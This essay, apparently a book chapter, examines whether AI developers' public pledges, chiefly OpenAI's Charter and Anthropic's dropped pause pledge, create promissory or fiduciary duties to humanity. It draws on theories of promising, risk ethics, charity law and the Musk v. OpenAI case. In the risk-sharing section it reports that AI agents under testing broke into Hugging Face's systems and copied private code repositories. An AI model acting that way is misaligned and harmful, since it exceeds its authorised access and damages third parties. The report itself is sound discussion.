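When Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in February 2026, it could have argued that the pledge was only an offer, which it was free to withdraw from anyone who had not accepted. That defense would fail if the pledge was a basic promise, because its readers would already have had claims that only they could give up. However, Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy. On the chapter's account, only the promisee controls whether the duty continues, so if the promisor may also revoke it, they have some other kind of relationship.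 OpenAI reserved no such right in its clause on stopping and assisting, so that clause is a better candidate for a basic promise.

### The strangers' note

The best-known argument for requiring acceptance is Fried's case of strangers who write to someone and promise to have only two children. Fried thinks the note does not bind them because a promisee must be able to decide whether to acquire a right against a promisor. The strangers may have been sincere and may have seriously bound themselves, but the recipient has no more say in the size of their families than if they had taken a vow at home and written to tell him about it.

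Fried's position may be milder than his reputation for requiring acceptance suggests. In a passage that Salice and Massin quote, he admits some unease about insisting on acceptance when a promise has clearly reached a promisee who is plainly delighted with it. He then says there must "at least be the option to refuse", which is close to Shiffrin's view.

By contrast, Reinach's theory implies that the note binds the strangers, provided they know who the recipient is and he knows who they are and what they have promised. It is hard to believe that he could then write back and demand that a couple he has never met stop at two children, or permit them to have a third. Reinach's defenders could answer that the recipient has a claim but no decent reason to use it, much like Sam's claim that Laura go jogging. But Sam could have a decent reason to use his claim, since he shares a flat with Laura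 and might need her to be out.

The recipient's failure to accept probably isn't the whole explanation, because Shiffrin doubts that the note would bind the strangers even if he accepted. Friedrich and Southwood's theory suggests a better explanation. People can trust someone to do something only if they have a stake in it, and the recipient has no stake in the strangers' family planning. If this is the right explanation, the case gives little support to an acceptance condition.

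### The newspaper advertisement

Thomson imagines advertising in the *Boston Globe* that she will go to bed before midnight every night in October, and inviting everyone in the Boston area to rely on this. Her advertisement is more like the Charter than the strangers' note is, since she addresses a whole population and cannot know who will read it. She thinks she has not given all Bostonians her word. Some will not see the advertisement, and those who do may wonder why they should care when she goes to bed.

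People do care about AGI, so a closer comparison would be an advertisement about something that matters to its readers. Suppose a factory owner announces in the newspaper that he will not run his noisy machines at night during October. A reader who is pleased to see this says nothing and goes to bed early. If the machines start up at two in the morning, she will probably think that he has broken his word to her, although she never accepted it. Her neighbour, who missed the advertisement, is just as tired and can complain just as loudly about the noise. But it would be a little odd for him to complain of a broken promise if he learned of the promise only afterwards. (He might say "he promised us", meaning the town.)

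The factory case suggests that readers need not reply if the promise matters to them, which favours Shiffrin's condition over a strict requirement of acceptance. Shiffrin suspects that Thomson requires only that the promisee understand the offer and not reject it. Shiffrin adds that when it is unclear why a promisor is addressing a particular stranger, the stranger may be able to reject the promise without telling him. If so, a Bostonian who reads Thomson's promise about her bedtime, shrugs and turns the page has rejected it.

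If so, a promisor may not know who has rejected his promise. The factory owner cannot tell which readers were indifferent to his promise and which were reassured by it. This need not release him, since he can keep the machines off for everybody. OpenAI could deal with its uncertainty about the Charter's readers in the same way, by stopping when the clause's conditions are met without asking who has a claim that it stop.

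### The candidate and the electorate

Shiffrin left open whether voting gives residents a real chance to reject a mayoral candidate's promise to mend the roads, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Residents vote on the candidate as a whole, so someone who likes her housing policy but thinks the roads are fine cannot reject the road promise without also rejecting the housing policy. If she wins, a resident who voted against her seems to be owed mended roads as much as anyone else. Children and many foreign residents also use the roads, and they had no vote.

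A resident who votes for the candidate because of the promise comes closest to accepting it. But ballots are secret, so the mayor will never know which residents these were, and on Roth's view a promisee must communicate her acceptance. A better argument may be that the electorate accepted the promise as a body when it elected her. An electorate has a recognised procedure for giving a single answer, while humanity has no such procedure for answering OpenAI.

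Roth does not rule out that groups can accept promises. But if promises to an electorate bind without acceptance, he suspects they bind differently and are unlikely to create duties owed to the promisee. On this view, the mayor acts wrongly if she neglects the roads, but she does not breach a duty owed to the people who live on them. If the same is true of OpenAI, the Charter may bind it without giving anyone a claim against it.

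Roth offers this view as a suspicion in a footnote. It follows fairly naturally from his theory, on which a duty is owed to the promisee because of what she has decided, so nothing is owed to a promisee who has decided nothing. Anyone persuaded by Sharadin's objections therefore has less reason to share the suspicion. The view also conflicts with how people talk. Residents who shout "you promised us" at a public meeting seem to be complaining on their own behalf.

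However, the mayor also works for the residents. She holds an office they gave her and spends their taxes, so she may owe them an honest effort with the roads even if her promise created only an undirected duty. OpenAI holds no public office, and most of humanity did not appoint it to any role. Campaign promises show that people can recognise a promise to a large public without asking whether each person accepted it, but such promises are weaker evidence that a company owes the public what it pledged.

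### How someone could reject a developer's pledge

If OpenAI wanted to give everyone the chance Shiffrin describes to reject its pledge without much burden, it would have to tell each person about the pledge in a language she understands and give her an easy way to decline, such as replying to a text message. It also could not penalize her for declining by cutting off her access to ChatGPT.

If the campaigner declined the clause on stopping and assisting, she would not be a promisee of that clause and would have no claim that OpenAI stop competing. OpenAI could still owe this to everyone else, and she would still be affected by AGI and by whatever OpenAI did.

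People who have read the Charter arguably already have a chance to decline its promises, since they can write to OpenAI or post in public that they do not want them. Refusing to use ChatGPT would be a poor substitute, because a person can dislike the product and welcome the pledge. If readers can decline by sending an e-mail and choose not to, they have a reasonable case for a claim under Shiffrin's condition, and the difficulty is confined to people who do not know that there is anything to decline.

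A person's silence is evidence of her attitude only if she would probably have spoken up had she felt differently. When a host announces that dinner will be fish and a guest says nothing, the host can fairly assume that she will eat it. A guest who has not yet heard about the fish would be silent even if she were allergic to it. The farmer who has never heard of OpenAI is like the second guest. He has not rejected the Charter, but he has had no opportunity to, and Shiffrin used non-rejection as the test so that people would have that opportunity. He may hear of the Charter in ten years and welcome it, but until then his silence cannot count for or against it.

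A defender of the pledge might reply that we can presume the farmer's agreement because a promise to benefit him places no burden on him. Doctors similarly presume consent when they treat an unconscious patient. But a doctor has to act before the patient can answer, whereas OpenAI can benefit the farmer without first making him a promisee. The presumption would also be wrong about some people, including the campaigner, and OpenAI cannot know how many others would refuse if asked.

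Someone who thinks a promise creates an obligation to whoever hears it may still think it must be accepted before anyone can enforce it. *The Conceptual Foundations of Contract Formation* notes that some legal systems give legal force to promises nobody has accepted, but it outlines a moral argument for requiring acceptance before enforcement. A man can come to owe a woman ten dollars just by promising it to her, but on this argument he cannot, without her agreement, give her a right to extract the money by force, whether directly or through a court. People who had read the Charter could then complain that OpenAI had broken its word to them, but they would have no right to compel it to perform.

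### What a vow requires

If a man promises his dead father that he will look after the family business, but does not think that his father still exists in some form, Roth would say that he has really made a vow or resolution to do it in his father's memory. A promise made to no one is also a resolution, which is a stronger commitment than an ordinary intention. If a promise requires acceptance, it seems natural to treat a pledge to people who never reply as a vow to do something for humanity's sake.

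Shiffrin describes a parent who commits to setting up a trust for a child who wants one, and makes clear that the commitment will stand even if the child later tries to waive it. This isn't a threat, but Shiffrin is unsure whether it can be a promise when the child has no power to cancel it, and suggests that it may be something like a vow of honour. The parent wants to benefit the child and may be more firmly bound than most promisors, but has given the child no say in the decision. OpenAI's commitment to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all could be a vow of this kind, since OpenAI gave the beneficiaries no way to cancel it.

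A vow can still give a developer strong reasons to act, one of which is integrity. OpenAI has called its duty to humanity its "primary" one, and if it dropped that duty as soon as it became expensive, it would show that it had never held the values it claimed. But integrity is a poor guarantee for the public, because it requires people to act on what they sincerely believe, and their beliefs can change. A man who vows to fast for a cause and then discovers that the cause is wicked does not show integrity by continuing to fast. If Anthropic sincerely concluded that pausing alone would make nobody safer, integrity may have been a reason to change its policy.

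Truthfulness adds a reason that concerns other people. A developer that publishes a pledge it does not intend to keep deceives its readers and wrongs them, even if none of them accepted the pledge. They can complain that it misled them, which is different from complaining that it broke a promise to them.

Truthfulness may also require a correction later. Thomson imagines telling a traveller who is hurrying to catch the 10:30 train that it is ten o'clock, and then seeing from the town clock that it is 10:23. If he is still nearby, she must shout or run after him, but she need not if she has a sprained ankle and he is a block away. OpenAI could correct a mistaken impression far more easily, by editing a page. If it has decided not to follow the clause on stopping and assisting, it is misinforming every new reader of the Charter until it does so. But a clear correction would satisfy this requirement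 even if OpenAI kept competing.

Roth also identifies a duty, before anyone accepts, to remain able to perform for as long as the promisor could reasonably expect an answer, though Roth suspects that the promisor does not owe this to the promisee either. For example, a man who has offered to drive his neighbour to hospital on Friday should not sell his car on Wednesday while she is deciding. OpenAI never asked for an answer to the Charter, so it is hard to say how long this duty would require it to remain able to keep it.

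### Fairness to people who keep their promises

According to Shiffrin, conventionalists such as Hume and John Rawls trace the duty to keep a promise to a more basic duty to use the practice of promising properly, for instance by not free-riding on it. Rawls relies on a principle of fairness, roughly that people who take the benefits of a just cooperative practice must do their share to keep it going.

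Thomson thinks that promises need no such practice. Two people in a society without trust could make its first promise if one could somehow communicate an invitation to rely and the other could accept it. She argues that if no pair could be the first to do this, it is hard to see how any later pair could.

If Rawls is right, though, the public may have a complaint that does not depend on having heard the pledge. A shopkeeper in Lima who pays her suppliers on the day she promised, even when she has to borrow money to do it, helps make it reasonable for people to take one another's word, as do millions of others. A developer benefits from that trust when it uses the language of commitment and people believe it. If it then breaks its commitment for its own convenience, it takes advantage of everyone who has kept theirs even when it was difficult, including the shopkeeper, who may never have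 heard of the company. The developer could therefore owe a duty of fairness to nearly everybody.

But the developer does not owe it to the shopkeeper as a promisee. She would have the same complaint if the developer had broken a promise to a catering firm, so her complaint does not depend on the pledge being addressed to humanity. She can demand that the developer do its share to keep up the practice, but she cannot demand the benefit it pledged or release it from the pledge. Infants, who have kept no promises, would have no complaint of this kind, even though the pledge was addressed to them as much as to her.

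Salice and Massin, following Gilbert, point out that everyone has the same standing to demand compliance with a general moral requirement. If the duty of fairness is such a requirement, the shopkeeper has only what Darwall calls representative authority, not the individual authority of a promisee.

It is also uncertain whether breaking a vow is unfair to people who keep promises. A chess player who says she will move her bishop but moves her knight breaks no rule of chess. Similarly, if the practice of promising requires acceptance, a developer that abandons an unaccepted pledge may not break any of the practice's rules. Conventionalists and their critics agree that custom determines which words and silences create a commitment, so the answer depends on how people treat corporate pledges.

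A critic could reply that a company exploits the practice of promising if it uses the language of promises to win trust and later points out that nobody accepted. The reply is persuasive when the company wrote "we commit" about its own conduct and hoped people would rely on it. It is less persuasive about a mission statement, which readers would not ordinarily take for a promise.

Shiffrin doubts that conventionalists can explain why breaking a promise is so seriously wrong. Language is also a useful convention, and journalists who write sloppily may do it some harm, but people usually regard sloppy writing as an intellectual failing. Breaking a promise to a friend seems much worse, although it does almost no damage to promising in general. Conventionalists have an easier answer for AI developers, because a single well-known breach could lead people to doubt every other laboratory's commitments.

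## The view that the public's claim comes from outside the pledge

In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens (2016) distinguishes obligations that people create by declaring them from obligations they have anyway, such as parents' obligation to feed their children. If a developer's obligation to the public is of the second kind, it doesn't depend on whether anyone heard, believed or accepted the pledge. The farmer who has never heard of OpenAI would have a claim against it even if OpenAI had never pledged anything.

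Such an obligation might come from the danger a developer exposes people to, or from the developer taking on a role like that of a trustee, who owes duties to people who never agreed to anything.

### Sharing the benefits of a danger

Suppose a mining company blasts rock above a village, and every villager runs a small risk of injury from falling stones. If the company keeps all the profits, many people would think it wrongs the villagers even in a year when no stone hits anyone. The villagers would have less to object to if the company also built a road and a clinic that left every one of them better off on balance. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

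OpenAI agrees that its work is dangerous. It has stated on its website that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world" (quoted in Not for Private Gain 2025). Altman also signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hardly anyone has agreed to run this risk. If Hansson is right, OpenAI may expose a person to it only if she gets a fair share of the benefits, and OpenAI wrongs each person it endangers without giving her that share.

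On this argument, each person has her own claim because she herself is in danger. Infants have one too, and so does the campaigner who wants nothing to do with OpenAI, since she cannot avoid the danger by declining the pledge.

Outsiders have already suffered some harm. Not for Private Gain (2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and copied several of its private code repositories. Hugging Face can complain about the break-in without mentioning the Charter, because OpenAI would have owed it protection from such an attack in any case. Someone who thinks that exposure to danger is enough for a claim would add that OpenAI also owed something to the companies its agents might have attacked but didn't. (Some philosophers disagree, because they deny that a risk wrongs anyone if it never leads to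 harm.)

The duty to share is conditional on creating the danger. A mining company that never blasts owes the village no clinic, and OpenAI could satisfy the duty by giving up AGI altogether. So the argument from risk shows at most that OpenAI may not both endanger people and keep the gains. It doesn't show that OpenAI must bring anyone the benefits of AGI.

Motorists also endanger pedestrians every day, and nobody thinks they owe each pedestrian a share of the benefits of driving. Hansson's principle allows for this, because pedestrians also ride in cars and buses and eat food that arrives by lorry. AI developers might say that they belong to a similar system, in which people put up with one another's risky technologies and everyone gains. But the farmer does nothing that endangers OpenAI, so the company can't point to a rough exchange of risks and would have to show that he actually benefits.

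It is hard to say how much he would have to receive. Suppose an activity gives a woman a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss that she values at $500,000. Her average loss is $500, so she would need a benefit worth more than that to be better off on average. Nobody can do this calculation for AGI with any confidence, because nobody knows the probability of a disaster.

Sharing also seems the wrong remedy for some dangers. A villager killed by a stone on the first day never gets to use the clinic, and if AGI killed everyone there would be no benefits to share. A critic could reasonably argue that developers who impose risks of this size owe people safety, or a say in whether to proceed, and that a share of the profits cannot replace either. To that critic, OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with a safer rival matters much more than its commitment to benefit everyone.

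### Whether the pledge becomes idle

The main objection to this view is that it makes the pledge redundant. If a man promises not to steal his neighbour's bicycle, he doesn't seem to give the neighbour anything new. The problem looks worse if a promisor binds himself by handing over some of his freedom to choose, as Hart thought. A company that already had to share its gains would seem to have no such freedom to hand over.

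Shiffrin discusses promises of this kind in "Immoral, Conflicting, and Redundant Promises", in *Reasons and recognition*. Riedener and Schwind cite her when they argue that breaking such a promise gives the promisee a further complaint. In their example, Brandon is about to emigrate and asks his old friend Alice to his farewell party. She ought to go even without promising. If she promises to go and then stays at home, he can complain both that she was a bad friend and that she broke her word.

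Their theory of how a promise changes an existing reason can explain the difference. Alice's friendship with Brandon already ruled out some considerations as reasons not to go, such as a mild preference for an evening at home. Her promise rules out more, and any that still count must be weightier to excuse her.

They also think that a promise multiplies the strength of the existing reason rather than adding a fixed amount to it. A promise to pass on a friend's regards creates a trivial duty, but a promise to an imprisoned friend to look after her daughter creates a very serious one. If every promise added the same amount, they argue, it would be hard to explain how the second promise could change so much. If they are right, a pledge makes the most difference where the duty behind it is already serious. A developer's pledge to protect people it is endangering would then make a substantial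 difference, provided that it is a promise at all.

A promise can also limit the promisor's right to judge whether the duty still holds. Riedener and Schwind imagine that Rose, a devout Christian, promises Sam that she will help to baptise his daughter for the good of the child's soul. Rose then loses her faith and comes to think that baptism is pointless. They hold that she still owes Sam her help if he could know all her arguments and still reasonably believe that baptism is good for the child. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous training partly because it had come to think that pausing alone would not make people safer. If the pledge was a promise, its force depends on whether the people it was made to could reasonably disagree after hearing Anthropic's arguments, and many well-informed people probably could.

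Even a pledge that is not a promise can acknowledge an existing obligation. When a hospital admits that it owes a patient compensation, the patient no longer has to prove the debt, which existed before the admission. Likewise, a developer that has said for years that AGI must benefit everyone will find it hard to claim later that outsiders have no stake in it.

A pledge can also fix an amount. The villagers may be sure that the mining company owes them something, but not whether that is a clinic or 3% of its revenue. Once the company has named 3%, they know what to demand. Several developers are creating the danger from AI together, so it also helps if one of them says what it will contribute. Anthropic's plan to commit 5% of its shares to a public fund comes closest to naming an amount in this way. But naming an amount does not make it fair. A company that owed the public 10% and pledged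 5% could keep its pledge and still owe another 5%.

Not everyone benefits from all of these additions. The farmer gains from an acknowledgement or a definite amount even if he never hears of it, since somebody else can cite it on his behalf. But he can complain of a broken promise only if he was a promisee, which depends on the earlier disputes about whether a promisee must hear, believe or accept the promise. If OpenAI endangers him and gives him no share of the benefits, he has the same complaint as anyone else exposed to the danger, and may have no other.

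### Trustees and guardians

Suppose a woman leaves $50,000 in trust for her newborn grandson, and her solicitor agrees to manage it. The solicitor is a fiduciary and owes the boy duties from the start, even though the boy hasn't accepted anything and can't understand the arrangement. A court-appointed guardian of a man with advanced dementia is also a fiduciary and owes him similar duties.

Fiduciary duties can be very strict. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, describes *Meinhard v. Salmon*, an American case in which two business partners had leased a property together. Near the end of the lease, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable one, which he took for himself without telling Meinhard. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a fiduciary owes "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", and the court held that Salmon had breached his duty because the opportunity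 had come to him through the partnership.

Lawyers disagree about what makes someone a fiduciary, but they commonly look for discretionary power over another person's interests and an undertaking to use it for that person. A burglar has power over the contents of a house but has not undertaken to look after them, and a neighbour who agrees to keep an eye on the house may have no power to do anything with it. In *Alberta v. Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada also required a defined person or class of persons vulnerable to the fiduciary's control.

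The fiduciary does not have to give the undertaking to the beneficiary; the solicitor gave hers to the grandmother. Similarly, OpenAI could have given its donors or public officials a binding undertaking for humanity's benefit, even if most of humanity never heard of it.

### Whether OpenAI is a fiduciary for humanity

The evidence that OpenAI gave an undertaking is fairly strong. The Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity reads like one. According to Not for Private Gain, Altman told Congress in 2023 that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had fiduciary duties to further its mission, and that its "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". By then, the nonprofit had raised $130.5 million from donors who, according to the campaign, believed in that mission.

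It is harder to show that OpenAI has the right kind of power. The solicitor can sell the boy's investments, and the guardian can decide where the man with dementia will live. OpenAI cannot make decisions like these on the public's behalf. Its technology can affect people's lives, but so can a car manufacturer's, and nobody thinks the manufacturer is a fiduciary for every pedestrian. To distinguish OpenAI, a defender would have to argue that a company with AGI could control people's prospects the way a government does.

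The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent defend a theory about governments that could support this argument. Their *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) argues that a state is a fiduciary for the people subject to its power, and that states together hold some powers in trust for humanity as a whole. This relationship does not require people's consent. Criddle and Fox-Decent draw on Kant, who thought that parents owe care to their child because they brought it into the world without its consent. They argue that a state's power over people is compatible with those people's freedom only if the state uses that power on their behalf.

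A company that gained comparable power might then owe comparable duties even if it had pledged nothing. But Criddle and Fox-Decent write about institutions that make and enforce law, and OpenAI does neither. Even if AGI gave OpenAI that kind of control, it might not be a trustee under their theory. If a private army took over a country's courts, most people would want it to leave, even if it promised to judge conscientiously.

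Critics doubt that the comparison works even for governments. Seth Davis argued in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014) that private fiduciaries serve identifiable beneficiaries with a fairly definite aim, whereas members of the public want incompatible things from officials. Latsonas similarly doubts that a duty as broad as the one in OpenAI's Charter could constrain the company at all.

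This objection is strongest against the duty to produce benefits. A trustee who manages money for three quarrelling siblings might be unable to find an investment that suits them all, but he clearly must not put the money into his own account. OpenAI accepted such a prohibition when it became a nonprofit in 2015. Its certificate of incorporation, which Latsonas quotes, declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose and barred its income or assets from going to directors or other private persons. A duty to benefit humanity may be too vague to determine which model directors should release, but still clear enough to prohibit them from enriching themselves.

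If OpenAI does have a fiduciary duty, the pledge supplies the undertaking, so the public's claim would depend partly on the pledge after all. But the pledge would not have to be a promise. It would be enough that OpenAI had taken on the role, just as it was enough that the solicitor agreed to manage the boy's money.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Charity law tests this view, because it binds property to the good of people who never accepted anything. Latsonas imagines a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a local library that is about to close. She can't keep the money, because the donors gave it for the library. But if she spends it on something else, usually neither the donors nor the library's users can sue her. That is mainly the job of the attorney general, the state government's chief lawyer, whose role descends from the English Crown's oversight of charities.

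According to Not for Private Gain, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe a special fiduciary duty to the public, and the attorneys general enforce that duty on the public's behalf. On this account, an attorney general is like a guardian who sues for a child because the child can't.

The resemblance is incomplete. Damages that a guardian wins for a child belong to the child, but money that an attorney general recovers from a dishonest charity director goes back to the charity's work, and someone who used to borrow books from the library receives none of it. She also cannot order the attorney general to sue. Her position is much like that of the elderly parents in Roth's example, who stood to gain from a promise he made to their son. A sceptic could therefore say that the director has a duty to serve a purpose but owes that duty to no member of the public.

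The will theory of rights supports the sceptic, because the attorney general controls the duty. The interest theory favours the library's users, because the duty exists for their sake. The bar on private lawsuits does not show which theory is right, because lawmakers have a practical reason to keep it even if each user has a moral claim. A charity that millions of people could sue might have to spend its money on lawyers.

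### The agreements on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn. OpenAI later proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control. In April 2025 Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop this. It argued that the public would lose an enforceable duty and get nothing comparable in return. The new corporation's shareholders could sue if its directors gave too little weight to profit in balancing it against the public benefit, but the intended beneficiaries could not sue. (Latsonas thinks that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue such a corporation, but observes that the state's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires.)

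The attorneys general allowed a restructuring in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions, which Not for Private Gain describes. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, these directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can require the corporation to hold back a model, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested a delay twice. The corporation must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

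These terms help to show who controls the duty. Two attorneys general settled them without a public vote, and the cap on investors' returns disappeared in the process. A beneficiary who thought the cap was the most valuable part of the old arrangement had no power to keep it. On matters other than safety and security, the directors may also balance the public's interest against the shareholders'. The public's position is therefore much weaker than that of the solicitor's young beneficiary, because the solicitor may not weigh the beneficiary's money against her own profits.

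The agreements also require the new corporation to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it carries out its mission. Not for Private Gain has asked it to confirm that it still stands by the commitment to stop and assist. The attorneys general negotiated and accepted the requirement to adopt the Charter, so even someone who thinks that promises need acceptance can say that OpenAI has now bound itself to them. But OpenAI would owe the duty to the attorneys general, and other people would benefit only indirectly, including the farmer, who lives in neither California nor Delaware and did not elect either of them.

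### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The best-known attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose in court came from Elon Musk, a co-founder who had donated about $38 million. In 2024 he sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust. They denied that there had been a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit. Such claims by donors do not usually reach trial, but Musk's did, in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

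On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the deadlines for his three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* explains that he had known for years about OpenAI's turn towards profit, or reasonably should have known.

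The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose. Under the verdict form, jurors were not to consider this question if they found that the claims had been filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. Musk asked the judge to make the result final so that he could appeal at once. By August 2026 she had not done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims, mainly about competition between OpenAI, Microsoft and Musk's AI company, were continuing alongside mediation.

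Musk lost because he had waited too long, which is a defence only against someone who could have sued earlier. Most members of the public could not have brought his claim in 2021 or at any other time. If he had won, the judgment would have shown that OpenAI had to answer to a donor who had helped to found it, but it might not have shown that OpenAI owed anything to people who had given it no money.

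## Whether humanity can hold a claim and release the pledger

Suppose OpenAI does owe something to people who never gave it any money. "All of humanity" could then mean every person separately or humanity as a body. A teacher who promises a pencil to all the children in her class owes one to each child, but if she promises them all a piano, she presumably owes a single piano to the class.

### An $82 billion fund

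Imagine that an AI developer pledges $82 billion to the world's 8.2 billion people, payable in five years, and that the pledge is a genuine promise. Five years later the developer keeps the money.

If the developer made a promise to each person, it owed each an equal share, $10, and has wronged 8.2 billion people by failing to pay it. If it made one promise to humanity as a body, it has committed a single wrong, with a shortfall of $82 billion. It never owed any individual $10, just as the teacher does not owe each child a few keys of the piano. The two readings also give different results if the developer does only part of what it promised, or does something else instead.

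| What the developer does | If it promised each person | If it promised humanity as a body |
|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | Wrongs 8.2 billion people by $10 each | Wrongs humanity by $82 billion |
| Pays everyone $5 | Wrongs 8.2 billion people by $5 each | Wrongs humanity by $41 billion |
| Pays half the people $10 and the rest nothing | Wrongs 4.1 billion people by $10 each | Wrongs humanity by $41 billion |
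| Spends the whole sum on medical research | Wrongs everyone who has not agreed to the change | May have kept its promise |

A promise to each person doesn't have to give each person a separate thing. A landlord who promises each of his ten tenants that he will mend the lift has made ten promises, and he can keep them all with one repair. In the same way, OpenAI could have promised every person that it would stop competing with a safer rival and start assisting it.

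Pledges that leave the amount or the recipients open are harder to classify. Jonker (2023), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, discusses a woman who has a duty to give 10% of her income to the people most in need. No needy person has a right to that 10%. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace suggests that she owes each of them a less definite duty to do her fair share towards relieving their need. Jonker points out that she might instead owe a definite sum to some of them and be free to choose which.

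If we treat Anthropic's plan for a public fund as a promise to humanity, it has the same ambiguity. On Wallace's reading, everybody could complain if Anthropic gave nothing, but nobody could complain merely because it chose to help other people instead. On the alternative reading, no particular person could complain until Anthropic had picked the recipients.

### Infants and people who hear late or never

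Most theories of promising require some uptake from the promisee, but the philosopher Hallie Liberto argues that a promise can bind before uptake. Her cases include promisees who receive or accept the promise late, and promisees who cannot yet act for themselves or never can. She also considers promises made to whoever will fit a certain description, before anyone does.

Promises made by letter are a familiar case of late uptake. Suppose a man writes to his sister, who is spending the winter in Antarctica, and promises not to sell their late mother's house before she comes home. He sells it before the letter arrives. When she reads the letter, she can reasonably say that he broke his promise, even though she did not know of it when he sold the house.

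Liberto proposes that uptake can take effect retroactively. The sister's later uptake would then support an obligation that her brother had from the day he posted the letter. The proposal could also help children in the case of the imaginary fund. A baby born on the day of the announcement will be five when the payment falls due. On Friedrich and Southwood's view, nobody could have promised her anything. But if uptake can take effect eighteen years back, she could, as an adult, hold the developer to its word, and the developer may have wronged her when she was five.

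The proposal makes it hard for a promisor to know what he owes. If the letter never arrives, there is no uptake to bind the brother retroactively. Either he was free to sell the house, although he had no way of knowing it, or he was bound without uptake, in which case it is unclear why uptake matters. This uncertainty is less of a problem for a developer, which can be sure that some people will hear of its pledge even if it cannot say who.

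The farmer who has never heard of OpenAI is also in a weaker position than the sister. Her brother chose her as the promisee and sent her the letter, so her late uptake completes something he started, whereas nobody has sent the farmer anything. If he learns of the Charter in ten years, after OpenAI has raced a safer rival, he will have little reason to decline the promise, because accepting it will give him a grievance and no burden. If he dies without hearing of it, there will be no uptake. Unless people like him can be promisees without uptake, a promise to each person falls short of a promise to all of humanity.

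### People who do not exist yet

A promise can seem to create an obligation to people who don't exist yet. A retiring head teacher might promise whoever gets her job that she will leave the accounts in order. If she leaves them in chaos, her successor has a complaint, even if he was still a student when she promised. A child born in 2040 would be a more extreme case of the same thing.

Jonker argues that a right can belong to "whoever" meets a description. He imagines a country whose law gives no rights to anyone outside its borders. A man sets a trap on the border, and it injures a woman who crosses. Before she crossed, she had no legal right to be safe from the trap, yet the man surely had a duty not to injure anyone who crossed. If he owed that duty to someone but nobody had a matching right, Hohfeld was wrong to pair such duties with rights.

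Jonker answers that the matching right belonged to whoever crosses the border. Such a right is "indefinite" because even someone who knew every present fact could not name its holder. He concedes that a critic could avoid indefinite right-holders by saying that the man is subject to a rule under which he will owe something to each person who crosses, but he suspects that this is the same claim in different words.

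On either description, a developer could owe $10 to each person alive on the day of payment. If the population had grown by 100 million, from 8.2 billion to 8.3 billion, the developer would need $83 billion, because $82 billion would pay each person only about $9.88. No one could calculate the cost of a promise to everyone who will ever live. The developer would have to say whether it had promised a fixed amount per person or a fixed total, and for how many generations.

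Some future people may exist only because a developer broke its word. If OpenAI had stopped competing, for example, many of its employees might have moved to other cities and had children with different partners. A woman born because OpenAI kept competing cannot easily say the breach left her worse off. Jonker thinks rights can still guide conduct in such cases, because they forbid certain acts without requiring a comparison of how well off different groups of people would be. She could therefore complain that OpenAI had broken a promise to her without claiming that she had lost anything.

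But the duty not to set traps exists whether or not anyone has made a promise. Jonker shows that a claim can exist before it has a definite holder, but not that a company can create such a claim by publishing a pledge. He also leaves open whether indefinite right-holders are compatible with the will theory. They would be hard to reconcile with it, because someone who will be born in 2040 cannot waive a claim today.

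### A state, a club and a crowd

If OpenAI made a promise to humanity as a body, it is less of a problem that infants and future people cannot accept the promise or release OpenAI from it. When one state promises another a shipment of grain, the receiving government can accept the promise, complain about delays or release the sender. The promise remains in force even if some citizens are babies and most have never heard of it.

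A club can accept a promise and later release the promisor. If a shop promises new boards to a chess club with forty members, the secretary can write back to accept, and the committee can later vote to release the shop. But if a passer-by shouts to two hundred people stranded at a railway station that he will give them $1,000, nobody can accept on behalf of the rest. If one woman calls out that he needn't bother, she has given up at most her own share of the money.

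Humanity is far more like the crowd than the club. It has no officers, no rule for counting votes, and nobody who can speak for it. Gilbert's theory requires both parties to a promise to express their readiness to be committed. The chess club can do this through its secretary, but humanity has no comparable way to express anything, so the theory implies that nobody can promise anything to humanity as a body.

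Reinach requires only that the promisee know of the promise, but even that is difficult to apply to humanity. A club knows of a shop's promise when the club's secretary has read the shop's letter, but it's unclear what it would mean for humanity to know something that most people don't.

Someone might reply that a party can hold a right without being able to exercise it, as the interest theory allows for infants, whose parents or guardians act for them. But to qualify, humanity would need interests of its own. The crowd at the station has no interest beyond those of the stranded passengers, and it will cease to exist when the train arrives. Humanity lasts longer, and some people think that the survival of the species or of its sciences matters beyond what it does for any individual. If they are right, humanity might hold a claim to be kept in existence. Even then, nobody has been appointed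 to exercise that claim on its behalf, and humanity will never become able to exercise it itself.

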